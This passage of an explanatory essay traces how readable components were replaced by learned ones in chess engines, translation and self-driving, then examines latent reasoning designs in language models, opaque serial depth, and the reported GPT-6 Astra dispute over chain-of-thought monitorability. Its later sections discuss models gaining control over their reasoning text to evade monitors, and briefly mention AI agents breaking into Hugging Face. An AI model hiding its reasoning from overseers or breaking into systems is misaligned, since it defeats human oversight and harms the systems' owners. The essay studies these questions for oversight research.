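The first term penalises the network for predicting a result that differs from the game's actual result $z$. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the probabilities produced by the look-ahead search, and the third keeps the network's weights small. None of the terms includes king safety or any other chess concept.

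AlphaZero trained on thousands of Google's specialised chips and overtook Stockfish after four hours. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. The match doesn't show how much Stockfish's readable evaluation weakened it, because the two programs also used different search methods and hardware. No such comparison was possible in Go, which had no strong handcrafted program. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, Go is so subtle that no scientist had found successful rules of thumb for it.

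In April 2020, a neural program called Leela Chess Zero beat Stockfish by 17 wins to 12, with 71 draws, in the final of the TCEC computer chess championship, according to Chess for All Ages' *Stockfish Wins TCEC S20; CCC 'Rapid 2021' Underway* (2021). That August, Stockfish's developers ran a cleaner experiment by adding a small neural network that could replace the handcrafted evaluation and leaving the search unchanged, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. The network was trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. It could run on ordinary processors because most of its calculations could be reused from one move to the next.

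Over 60,000 games, the version with the network scored 63% against the version without it. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player who is $D$ points stronger should score

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}},$$

so 63% is a gain of about 93 points. A second test, with more time and more processors, gave 89. This is a rare direct measurement of a legibility tax in units of performance.

Rivals copied the method within months. The commercial program Komodo released its neural version, Dragon, on 10 November 2020, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Dragon by Komodo Chess*. Its team estimated the gain at 170 to 200 points, as Copeland reported in *Komodo Releases Powerful New 'Dragon' Chess Engine*. By February 2021, a separate league for programs with this kind of network had eight entrants. AlphaZero had shown what networks could do almost three years before Stockfish adopted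 one, but copying became common only once a network could run on an ordinary computer. This suggests that developers had kept the handcrafted evaluation more because of hardware costs than because they wanted to be able to read it.

Stockfish's developers kept the old evaluation for another three years without improving it. They deleted it from the development version in July 2023, as Soszynski noted in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, and Stockfish 16.1 was the first official release without it. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, the text of the change, explains that the old evaluation was about a quarter of the program's code and by then did little except judge positions that were nearly decided. The developers had hoped it would supply ideas for the network's inputs, but this "did not materialize". Three tests of 100,000 games each showed that deleting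 it weakened the program by about 2 points.

Stockfish's developers removed the last readable part of its evaluation because it was a burden to maintain, even though it still made the program very slightly stronger. This fits the idea that systems can become opaque when nobody is selecting for legibility, and a small reward for legibility might have been enough to keep the code. Some users objected. In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one called the network a black box, and another said that grandmasters learned from comparing the two evaluations. A third replied that they could keep using an old version. The old evaluation was already good enough to beat any human, but that didn't save it because the developers were competing against other programs.

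By the time Stockfish removed its handcrafted evaluation, the evaluation had also fallen further behind the network. *SF wiki exploration*, a forum copy of Stockfish's documentation, puts the gap at about 250 Elo points, which means a program using the handcrafted evaluation should score about 19% against one using the network. The gap grew partly because the network improved and partly because nobody was improving the handcrafted evaluation, so 250 points overstates how much strength a well-funded readable design would have lost.

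Developers have since added human chess knowledge to the new design. In 2026, Stockfish 18 gave the network additional inputs that mark which pieces are under threat. The release gained up to 46 points over Stockfish 17, though that figure includes improvements to the search and other parts. Brooks could fairly cite this as human knowledge that moved to a different part of the system. People can read these inputs, but not how the network uses them, which is still encoded in its learned numbers.

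### Self-driving, where mistakes are expensive

Readable steps were easy to replace in chess and translation because the two fields share several conditions. Developers could score a new version within days, as Stockfish's developers did with tens of thousands of test games. Data were plentiful, since AlphaZero generated its own and Google had far more translated text than public research sets contained. A bad version lost a game or mistranslated a Facebook post. In driving, there is plenty of data about ordinary journeys but little about the rare events that kill people, and a bad version can kill someone.

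In the traditional design for a self-driving car, engineers can read what each part of the software passes to the next. Perception software lists the objects around the car with their positions and speeds, prediction software estimates where they will go, and planning software chooses a path. After a near miss with a cyclist, an engineer can check whether the perception software failed to list the cyclist or the prediction software estimated the wrong path.

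Tesla has removed many of these interfaces. It said that version 12 of its driving software, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with a network trained on video. Wayve, a British company that wants to supply many carmakers, has built its business on end-to-end learning from the start. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, also trains large networks but keeps structured intermediate outputs, such as objects and the layout of the road, which other software can check. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier, argues for keeping parts of the system separate, including one perception system that uses cameras and another that uses radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers).

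One argument for building self-driving systems from separate parts is that changes are easier to test. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles that people drive. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are safer, using deaths alone, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death, because a system as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of getting that far ($e^{-3} \approx 0.05$). If the company then retrains the whole network, those miles are weaker evidence about the new version. A company with separate parts can retest the one it changed, although it still has to check how the parts work together.

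Redundancy also makes failures less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera system and a radar system each miss a dangerous object once in 10,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both miss the same object only once in 100 million hours. But if just 1% of the camera system's failures have a cause that also defeats the radar, both fail about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often. Engineers can look for shared causes more easily when each system produces a list of objects, because they can compare the two lists.

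An end-to-end developer can answer that the interface causes accidents. A list of objects leaves out a pedestrian's hesitation, or the chance that a child is following a ball into the road, unless someone thought to include it. Sutton's point about complexity applies here too. Hybrid designs lose less information by passing learned vectors along with the list, but then the list may no longer explain what the car does. Engineers can check this with the test used for the loan model, by deleting the cyclist from the list in a simulation and seeing whether the planned path changes. If it doesn't, the car is relying on something other than the list.

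Crash statistics can't yet show which design is safer. The crash rate for driverless taxis measures the software alone, but in privately owned cars whose drivers must stay alert, a driver can brake in time to prevent a crash the software would have caused. Companies also differ in which crashes they count, from minor contact to those that set off an airbag, and cars crash less often per mile on motorways than in cities. Even a fair comparison would mix the effect of readable interfaces with those of extra sensors, detailed maps and a restricted service area.

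The serious consequences of failure give developers a reason to keep readable interfaces, but Tesla's choice shows that they don't force developers to do so. The reason is strongest for a company that operates driverless cars and has to answer for every crash. A company that sells driver assistance gains less from readable interfaces because it can rely on the driver for part of its safety case.

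### Losing a readable part is not gaining a foreign concept

In translation and chess, competing developers replaced hand-designed steps with learned ones within about a year of the learned versions becoming better and affordable. This supports the premises that developers copy successful designs and that opacity spreads with those designs. It is much weaker evidence that the winning systems use concepts people can't understand, because nobody had to look inside the networks to decide they were better.

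The old systems were also harder to understand as a whole than in parts. Anyone could read Stockfish's term for king safety, but its developers had set the weights partly by automatic tuning, and no one could follow a search through 70 million positions a second. In machine translation, people could trace a wrong word to an entry in the phrase table, but not see why the entry had the probability it did.

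The networks may still contain many familiar concepts. Representing whether the king is safe should help a network predict who will win, and researchers have found chess concepts inside AlphaZero and taught some of them to grandmasters. But replacing the handcrafted evaluation made Stockfish's chess knowledge untranslated, in the sense used for the loan model. Until 2023, people could learn how Stockfish evaluated king safety by reading its source code. Now they have to find out whether the network represents king safety at all, and where.

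## Reasoning that is not written out, and what it saves

A language model's chain of thought is the closest thing it has to the readable steps that developers removed from chess and translation software. Developers introduced it because reasoning in text makes models better at hard problems, not so that people could read it. If a cheaper method worked as well, developers would have a commercial reason to switch. Researchers have built several candidates that keep some or all of the reasoning in the model's internal numbers.

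### Why the reasoning passes through text

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) gives the example of calculating how many days John, who writes 20 pages a day, will need to write three books of 400 pages each. A model that reasons in text writes 3 × 400 = 1200 and then 1200 ÷ 20 = 60. The division needs the result of the multiplication, and once the model has written "1200", it can use all its layers again for the division. Two dependent steps like these probably fit into one pass through the layers, but several hundred may not, which is why Korbak and colleagues expect long reasoning to appear in the text.

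A model keeps some of the reasoning it doesn't write out. The software caches internal numbers from earlier tokens so that the model can use them when processing later ones, but each layer can only use results from lower layers. If a model with 60 layers works something out at layer 50, it can use that result for the next token only from layer 51 onwards, which leaves ten layers to build on it.

A model does many operations in a single pass, but mostly in parallel. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use complexity theory to explain why this isn't enough for every problem. Under widely believed conjectures, a computer can solve some problems in a reasonable number of steps that no shallow circuit can solve, however many operations it does in parallel. Planning a series of actions whose results depend partly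 on chance is one of them. This suggests that a model would struggle to do much planning within one pass. However, the theory concerns what happens as problems grow without limit, so we can't use it to determine how hard a task must be before a particular model has to write out its reasoning.

Models write their chain of thought in ordinary language because they learn from human text first. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever leads to high scores, comes later and rewards the model for correct answers. It favours text that is useful to the model, whether or not people can follow it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that reinforcement learning has so far shaped the chain of thought less than learning from human text has, but that this may change if developers scale it up significantly.

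Many everyday questions can be answered in one pass through the model. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) reviews evidence that models sometimes reach an answer internally before they write the reasoning for it.

### How much a token can carry

Writing something down as a token loses most of the detail in the vector that produced it. If a model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token carries at most

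$$\log_2 200{,}000 \approx 17.6 \text{ bits}.$$

If the top-layer vector has 8,192 numbers stored at 16 bits each, it occupies 131,072 bits, about 7,400 times as much.

Both figures are upper limits, and neither measures useful information. A predictable token carries almost none. Many of the vector's bits may be noise or duplicate other bits, and the cache preserves some of the rest for later tokens. The channel could be much wider, but it doesn't follow that a model would reason 7,400 times better, or even twice as well, if it could pass on the whole vector. We need experiments to find out whether a wider channel would improve reasoning.

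### Coconut: vectors in place of words

The best-known attempt to do without the words is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. The model reads the question as usual. It then takes the vector at the top layer and, without choosing a token, feeds that vector back in at the bottom as its next input. It does this a set number of times and then returns to ordinary text for the answer. In the notation of *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), slightly simplified, each step is

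$$h_t = F(x, e_1, \dots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t),$$

where $x$ is the question, $F$ is the transformer, $h_t$ is the top-layer vector and $e_{t+1}$ is the next input. The function $g$ either leaves the vector unchanged or applies a learned transformation. For the problem about John's books, someone reading the output would see only "The answer is 60".

A model can't do this without special training, because it has never received such vectors as inputs. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes how Coconut's training starts from written solutions and replaces the steps with vectors in stages. The training might replace the multiplication first and the division later.

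Coconut can save tokens, and it may also search better. When a logic puzzle branches, a model that writes out its reasoning has to pick one branch to follow. Hao and colleagues found that a single vector can represent several possible next steps at once, so the model can explore the branches together and drop the bad ones later. Coconut did better than written reasoning on some logic tasks that needed a lot of search.

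### Recurrent depth: the same layers again

A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped model, passes its data through the same layers several times before it writes each token. If it has 24 layers and runs them four times, it does 96 layers' worth of computation but only has to store 24. Its chain of thought can look just like that of an ordinary model, but it can do more steps of reasoning between one token and the next.

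Looping saves memory rather than computation. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares models of equal depth that run their shared layers one, two, four or eight times. A model with 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and four loops performed about as well as an unlooped model with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as an unlooped model with a billion. A developer might accept this to save memory, but one short of computing power would do better with the unlooped billion-parameter model.

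Running extra loops after training helps less and less, according to *Parcae* (2026). The benefit of looping also depends on the task. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) cites earlier work in which looping helped especially with reasoning, and *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) cites a comparison in which looped models did much worse at memorising. The most favourable result that the latter mentions came from a looped model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, and whose advantage grew with scale. But its developers used proprietary data and a proprietary design, so outsiders can't easily check whether looping already gives commercial models an advantage.

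### The full-bandwidth transformer

In August 2026, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) proposed a design that keeps the text, in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*. Their model chooses a token in the normal way, but the top-layer vector travels back to the bottom along with it. The next input is

$$u_t = (W^H h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W^G e_t).$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the vector from which the model chose the last token, $e_t$ is the list of numbers for that token, and $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices. The function $\sigma$ turns each entry into a number between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The token therefore determines how much each entry of $W^H h_{t-1}$ is scaled down. If an entry is 3 and its scaling factor is 0.2, the entry becomes 0.6.

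This adds two matrix multiplications per token, less than 1% of the computation in a normal pass. Users still see ordinary text, so they cannot tell from the output that information also returns to the first layer by another route.

Feedback makes a model hard to train. Ordinary transformers train quickly because the text is known in advance, so the software can process every position at the same time. With feedback, the input at position 500 depends on the top-layer vector from position 499, which depends on the one from position 498, and so on back to the start. Processing the positions in order would be far too slow.

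Wang and colleagues approximate the chain with repeated passes over the whole text. On the first pass, the model processes the text normally and the software keeps every top-layer vector. On the second pass, the software moves each vector one place to the right, combines it with the token there, and runs all the positions again in parallel. A third pass does the same with the vectors from the second. Each pass after the first adds one feedback step, so three passes train the model on two steps, although in use the chain may run for thousands of steps.

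The feedback was unstable when a quarter of the training used two passes and the rest used one. The model worked at the depth it had trained on, but its predictions got worse beyond that depth. Switching 3% of the training to three passes kept the model stable through 30 feedback steps. It is unclear why three passes are enough.

The models had a billion parameters and trained on up to 400 billion tokens. After further training to follow instructions, the largest one solved 71.0% of a set of school maths problems with feedback on and 67.9% with it off. A standard model solved 68.4% after training on the same number of tokens and 70.1% after a trillion. On a programming test, the model with feedback scored 47.2%, between the standard models' 44.9% and 50.0%. Overall, the full-bandwidth models matched or approached standard ones trained on about 1.5 times more tokens.

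The extra passes use up most of the apparent saving in training. With 75% of training on one pass, 22% on two and 3% on three, the average is 1.28 passes per token, so 400 billion tokens take as much compute as 512 billion in normal training. If the equivalent standard model needs 600 billion, the saving is about 15%. In another run with more three-pass training, the average was 1.5 and the saving would be zero.

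The design is economically attractive because a developer who has run out of good text can get more from the same tokens. The developer pays for the extra passes once, while every customer gets a better model at almost the same cost per token. The model also sometimes wrote shorter chains of thought, which would reduce costs further, but this effect was weaker after instruction training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the instruction examples, which contained ordinary written reasoning, taught the model to write everything out again. They also acknowledge that their design makes the chain of thought harder to monitor.

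### What holds latent reasoning back

The need to train in sequence also complicates reinforcement learning. Developers often want to score reasoning that a slightly different version of the model produced. A normal transformer can score all the tokens at once, but a full-bandwidth one has to rebuild its internal vectors in order or approximate them. Wang and colleagues suggest approximations but haven't tested them in training. Their current design is also incompatible with a common way of speeding up models by generating several tokens at a time.

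Reinforcement learning has mostly produced disappointing results for latent reasoning so far. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) cites negative results for Ouro, a leading looped model, and for a Coconut-style model, where the training method had no intermediate tokens to adjust. It claims to have found an exception in chess. These results matter commercially because current models learned to write long, useful chains of thought through reinforcement learning.

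Models also have no human examples of latent reasoning to learn from. People have written down a huge number of worked solutions, which a model can use to learn what a sensible next step looks like, but there is no similar collection of good internal vectors. Researchers get around this by using written reasoning as a guide. In CODI, for example, a model learns to match its internal vectors to those it has when it writes its reasoning out. But this makes the model less likely to find ways of reasoning that are much better than the written kind.

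Ferreira and colleagues (2026) compared CODI and a related method, SIM-CoT, with written reasoning and with no reasoning. All the models came from the same one-billion-parameter base model.

| Method | School maths (GSM8K) | Common-sense questions (ECQA) |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| Written reasoning | 61.9% | 62.9% |
| Latent reasoning (CODI) | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| Latent reasoning (SIM-CoT) | 56.1% | 64.4% |

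On the maths problems, latent reasoning gave a little over four fifths of the benefit of written reasoning, in fewer steps. On the common-sense questions, it did better than written reasoning but worse than answering immediately. A company would be unlikely to give up readable reasoning for these results, though it might if it cared more about speed than accuracy.

Other results from 2026 are mixed or negative. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that models can do some useful computation that isn't visible in their text, but training didn't produce a benefit that lasted at test time. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a proof that high certainty makes a latent reasoner carry out steps more precisely but explore less. A model that keeps several branches open, as Coconut does, may therefore be less reliable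 at long calculations.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests Coconut and CODI on models no larger than four billion parameters. Testing on small models can make a method look worse than it is, because a larger model has richer vectors to pass on, or better than it is, because a larger model may already get most of the benefit from text. Frontier developers can settle the question by testing these methods on larger models, but they have little reason to publish a success.

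If models stopped writing out their reasoning, overseers might still have something to read. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that the geometry of latent thoughts closely resembles that of written reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues gave their models hints such as "I think the answer is 1020" and tried to detect when a hint had changed the answer. How well this worked depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in text. The most consistent detector was a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations at the answer. However, it was trained on labelled examples of this one behaviour, whereas someone reading a chain of thought can notice a problem that nobody thought to look for.

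### Opaque serial depth

The designs differ in how much reasoning they allow between readable points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose measuring this by a model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through a human-readable step. They count simple operations that must happen one after another, and ignore how many happen side by side. Adding eight numbers, for example, has a depth of three, because you can add them in four pairs, then add the four results in two pairs, then add the last two.

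Finding the shortest possible chain for a whole network is usually impractical, so researchers calculate an upper limit. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues get limits between 4,490 and 11,662, depending on the model's size.

The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter rule. Text counts as a readable step if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, the output contains only tokens learned in that way, and nobody has since modified the model to treat those tokens as a code for something else. Coconut's vectors fail this test, as does the vector that a full-bandwidth transformer sends back alongside its text. An earlier version of the paper appeared in September on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

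For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers and a maximum text length of $S$ tokens, their measure is roughly

$$L \times (4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17),$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Take a model with 24 layers, vectors of 2,048 numbers and texts of up to 32,768 tokens. Since $\log_2 2{,}048 = 11$ and $\log_2 32{,}768 = 15$, its depth is

$$24 \times (44 + 15 + 17) = 24 \times 76 = 1{,}824.$$

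Running all the model's layers four times per token quadruples its depth to 7,296. With ten loops, the depth is 18,240. Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 among open models that reason in text. If the same model took 1,000 Coconut steps without looping, its depth would be about 1.8 million. A full-bandwidth version that wrote 1,000 tokens would have roughly the same depth, even though all 1,000 tokens would be visible.

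Wang and colleagues point out that their feedback doesn't make the whole computation fundamentally deeper, because a standard model also passes through all its layers once for each token. This is consistent with the Redwood figure. But unlike a full-bandwidth model, a standard model has to put the results into words after every pass.

The depth of ordinary transformers has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues expect it to double every three to four years if current trends continue, so running a model's layers twice adds as much depth as several years of normal growth. They consider it plausible that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is two or three times as deep as the company's earlier models.

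A developer can calculate the measure before training starts, but it shows how much hidden reasoning a design allows, not how much a model does. A chain of thought that has turned into gibberish still counts as readable under the Redwood rule, so a model can have a low depth and still be hard to monitor. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by contrast, scores high largely because of a long, repetitive calculation on 16 numbers at a time, which is too simple to hide any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues treat its score as a flaw in their definition. Figures calculated by different methods also can't be compared. The Redwood method gives the smallest Gemma 3 model a depth of 1,954, less than half of Google's figure, because it allows more work in each step.

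### The monitorability tax

Developers can also make reasoning more readable by using a smaller model and letting it write for longer. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers reported on a family of models whose initial training differed in computation by a factor of about a hundred. They gave all the models the same kind of reinforcement learning and ran each with different amounts of reasoning. On science, maths and programming tests, a small model that reasoned for a long time could match a large one that reasoned briefly, and at equal scores the small model was easier to monitor. It also used more computation per answer, and OpenAI called this extra computation a monitorability tax.

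In a hypothetical example, a large model costs $10 per million tokens and writes 2,000 tokens to solve a problem, for a total of 2 cents. A smaller model costs $2 per million tokens but needs 15,000 tokens, for a total of 3 cents, or 50% more. The customer may also have to wait longer. If the large model writes 100 tokens a second and the small one writes 200, the small model takes 75 seconds to answer and the large one takes 20.

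OpenAI uses the same term for a second comparison, in which the developer has a fixed amount of extra computation. Using it on the small model, rather than on longer reasoning by the large model, gives slightly worse answers but reasoning that is much easier to monitor. Here the tax is the small loss in capability. OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance, and it left waiting time out of the comparison.

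This is one of the few direct estimates of a legibility tax in language models, but it compares models that all reason in text, so it doesn't measure what a developer would lose by refusing to use latent feedback. The full-bandwidth experiments suggest that, at the scale of a billion parameters, the developer could make up for that loss by training a standard model on about 1.5 times more tokens. A developer with plenty of text and computing power could do this without its customers noticing any difference. One that has already used all the good text it can find would have to accept a weaker model or compensate in some other way.

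## GPT-6 Astra and recurrent depth in a commercial model

The published experiments with loops and vector feedback mostly used small models, so they couldn't show whether a large AI company would put such a design into a product. In September 2026, reporters claimed that OpenAI had done this with GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship. OpenAI published test results on how well overseers can monitor Astra but kept its architecture secret, so outsiders debated the design without being able to inspect it.

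### The leak, the reply and the release

On 1 September, the technology publication *The Information* reported that Astra loops some of its layers, a technique known as recurrent depth, citing a person with knowledge of the model's development. According to the article, the technique improved Astra's performance but left less of its thinking in the text. This wasn't necessarily a serious problem in Astra, but it had caused concern inside OpenAI that developers might take the technique further.

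Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, quotes an early reaction from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. He was referring to an informal line. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues, a group of around forty researchers, had recommended in a paper that developers consider how their design decisions affect monitorability, but they did not rule out any design. TNW (2026) notes that people on both sides of the Astra dispute co-wrote the paper.

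Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on Wednesday that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also said chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but for reasons unrelated to architecture.

OpenAI announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Selected customers got it first, and The Stack reported that all paying subscribers would get it within days. According to Axios, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might eventually see Astra as the start of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI reported in the system card, which describes its tests of the model, that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

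### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI has been open about the fall in monitorability but vague about the loops. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka thinks Astra very probably loops some of its layers, but he still treats this as a rumour because Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

Kahn reports something closer to a confirmation, writing that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Yet Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI and the first author of the 2025 paper, wrote that the day a leading laboratory trained a large recurrent model would be one of the darkest in AI, and that "this day is not today". The two statements are compatible if Korbak meant a model that passes its reasoning from token to token in vectors, as Coconut does, which is a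 much larger step than repeating a few layers within one token.

| Claim about Astra | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| It loops some of its layers | Reported; OpenAI has published no description | *The Information*'s source; Kahn |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | OpenAI's statement; no outside check | Pachocki |
| Its reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's | Confirmed | OpenAI's system card; UK AISI's tests |
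| OpenAI deliberately limited what outsiders can see, to gain capability | Reported; OpenAI has not confirmed it | Press reports that TNW mentions |
| The number of layers and loops | Unknown | |

### Counting the layers

Astral Codex Ten, a blog by one of the people behind the forecast *AI 2027*, tests Pachocki's reply with a small example. (*AI 2027* had predicted that AIs would start to reason in vectors people can't read, so the blogger had a stake in the question.) Suppose a model has four layers, and data pass through the middle two three times. The order is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, which makes eight layers of processing. In general, if $a$ layers run once and $b$ layers run $r$ times, the depth is

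$$D = a + rb,$$

which here is $2 + 3 \times 2 = 8$.

The best argument for Pachocki's position is that a looped model with a depth of eight can do the same number of dependent steps between tokens as an ordinary eight-layer model. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, and few people treated that doubling as a threat to oversight. People who accept an ordinary model of a given depth seem to have little reason to object to a looped one of the same depth.

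OpenAI has never said how many layers GPT-4 has. Astral Codex Ten guesses 120 for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra, purely for illustration. If 120 is right, Pachocki's statement allows Astra a depth of up to 240. OpenAI could reach 240 with that many ordinary layers, with 120 layers run twice, with 60 run four times, or with 20 run once and another 22 run ten times. His statement therefore doesn't establish how much looping Astra uses, or whether it uses any.

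A depth in this range isn't unusual. Ouro-Thinking, a model with only 2.6 billion parameters from the Chinese company ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times, for a depth of 192.

The choice of GPT-4 as the baseline matters more. GPT-4 came out three and a half years before Astra. If depth doubles every three to four years, as Sheffield and colleagues expect of ordinary transformers, it would have grown by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2 between the two models. So even at the top of Pachocki's range, Astra would be about as deep as the trend predicts. But overseers also want to know how Astra compares with the model it replaced, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol had 80 layers, Astra could be three times as deep and still be within a factor of two of GPT-4.

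The reply is a good answer to the most alarming reading of the leak. A model with a depth of 240 still has to write a token after every 240 layers, while a Coconut-style model doesn't. Some critics accepted this. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report "very bad if true", but after Pachocki's post he wrote that the design was less bad than he had assumed.

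The reply is much weaker as reassurance about monitoring in general, because a better-trained model may solve harder problems at the same depth.

### The fear of a precedent

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than that OpenAI had made the technique normal, and that rivals would copy and extend it until nobody could read the reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wasn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but thought the risk of a slippery slope towards many loops was very bad.

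A recent incident illustrates what would be lost if humans could no longer read models' reasoning. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened.

How readily developers will add more loops depends on what they must give up for them. Astral Codex Ten notes that every loop uses computation that the model could have used to write more tokens. With a budget for 10,000 passes through 120 layers, a model that loops them all twice can write 5,000 tokens, and one that loops them a thousand times can write ten. The best balance between loops per token and number of tokens lies somewhere in between. For Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small looped model released in July 2026, the developers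 settled on two passes. Raschka reports that further passes brought them only small gains and made training slower and less stable.

These limits come from today's training methods and could change. Only weeks before the leak, researchers published the full-bandwidth transformer, which makes one kind of feedback much easier to train. If a method like that made long private reasoning worthwhile, a developer who already had a looped model in production would probably find it easier to adopt such reasoning.

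Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, did not think the chain of thought was worth defending as a principle. He argued that it was always going to be too fragile to serve as a long-term safeguard, and that relying on it was a mistake. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that something useful shouldn't be broken early just because it will eventually break, especially without a replacement. Achiam may well be right about the long run, but his argument isn't a reason for OpenAI to give up the chain of thought early.

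### Why Astra became harder to monitor

OpenAI's tests showed that Astra can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning and has more control over what its reasoning text contains. UK AISI tested the model before release and also found it more opaque than its predecessors. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said these capabilities could help Astra avoid detection, according to The Stack.

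The evidence has gaps. UK AISI didn't have time to finish testing Astra as an agent, and it warned that some of the maths problems it used might have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI's researchers also said that monitors still worked reliably when they could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning, and the company uses such monitors in practice.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the size of the first change. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. Without written reasoning, Astra's was between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra did so well that parts of the test no longer distinguished between easy and hard questions. Leaving those parts out gave 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low. Even that figure means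 that Astra can often do, within its layers, work that would take a person several minutes.

Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gave three reasons for thinking architecture wasn't to blame. Better initial training makes models smarter even when they write nothing down. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning. And they now work with people, other AIs and software tools, so their reasoning gets mixed with messages that developers have to supervise. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what a model writes in its chain of thought, because doing so may teach the model to write what its overseers want to see. But if reasoning and messages are mixed, training on the messages can shape the reasoning too.

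OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examines these causes more systematically. It covers four parts of a model's development: pretraining (the initial training on text), architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on data generated by other models. Inc. Russia reports that the study included models from GPT-5 to Astra. Monitorability is hard to measure directly, so the researchers instead measured how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how far it can control what its chain of thought contains.

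Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved models' ability to reason without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase models' control over what they write in their chain of thought. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

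The study supports most of what Pachocki, one of its senior advisers, said in September. It also qualifies his claim about architecture, because some architectural changes do affect how much a model can do without text. The small effect that OpenAI claims for Astra's design therefore depends on the company keeping the depth low.

More surprisingly, Astra's control over its chain of thought rose during reinforcement learning. In March 2026, OpenAI had reported that models were poor at this kind of control. In two families of open-weight models, larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell quickly with more training after the initial stage. That trend seemed to protect monitoring, because developers were doing more of this training every year. On reasoning texts of around 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed instructions about what the text should contain only 1.7% of the time, compared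 with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. The earlier trend reversed within about six months, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any current trend.

According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over the text were no better at getting past monitors in some of the tests. The researchers therefore treat control as an indirect sign of risk.

UK AISI's results support this. In May 2026, it published a report on how the foundations of oversight were likely to erode, and it then began tracking them in its tests of unreleased models. Taylor and colleagues, who published the results on 2 December, count an agent as monitorable to the extent that overseers can catch it when it does something undesirable. This is closer to what overseers need than either of OpenAI's stand-ins. They found a decline in many of the properties that monitorability depends on, which is the strongest evidence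 that the problem isn't just a product of how OpenAI measures its own models.

### Would scale alone have had the same effect?

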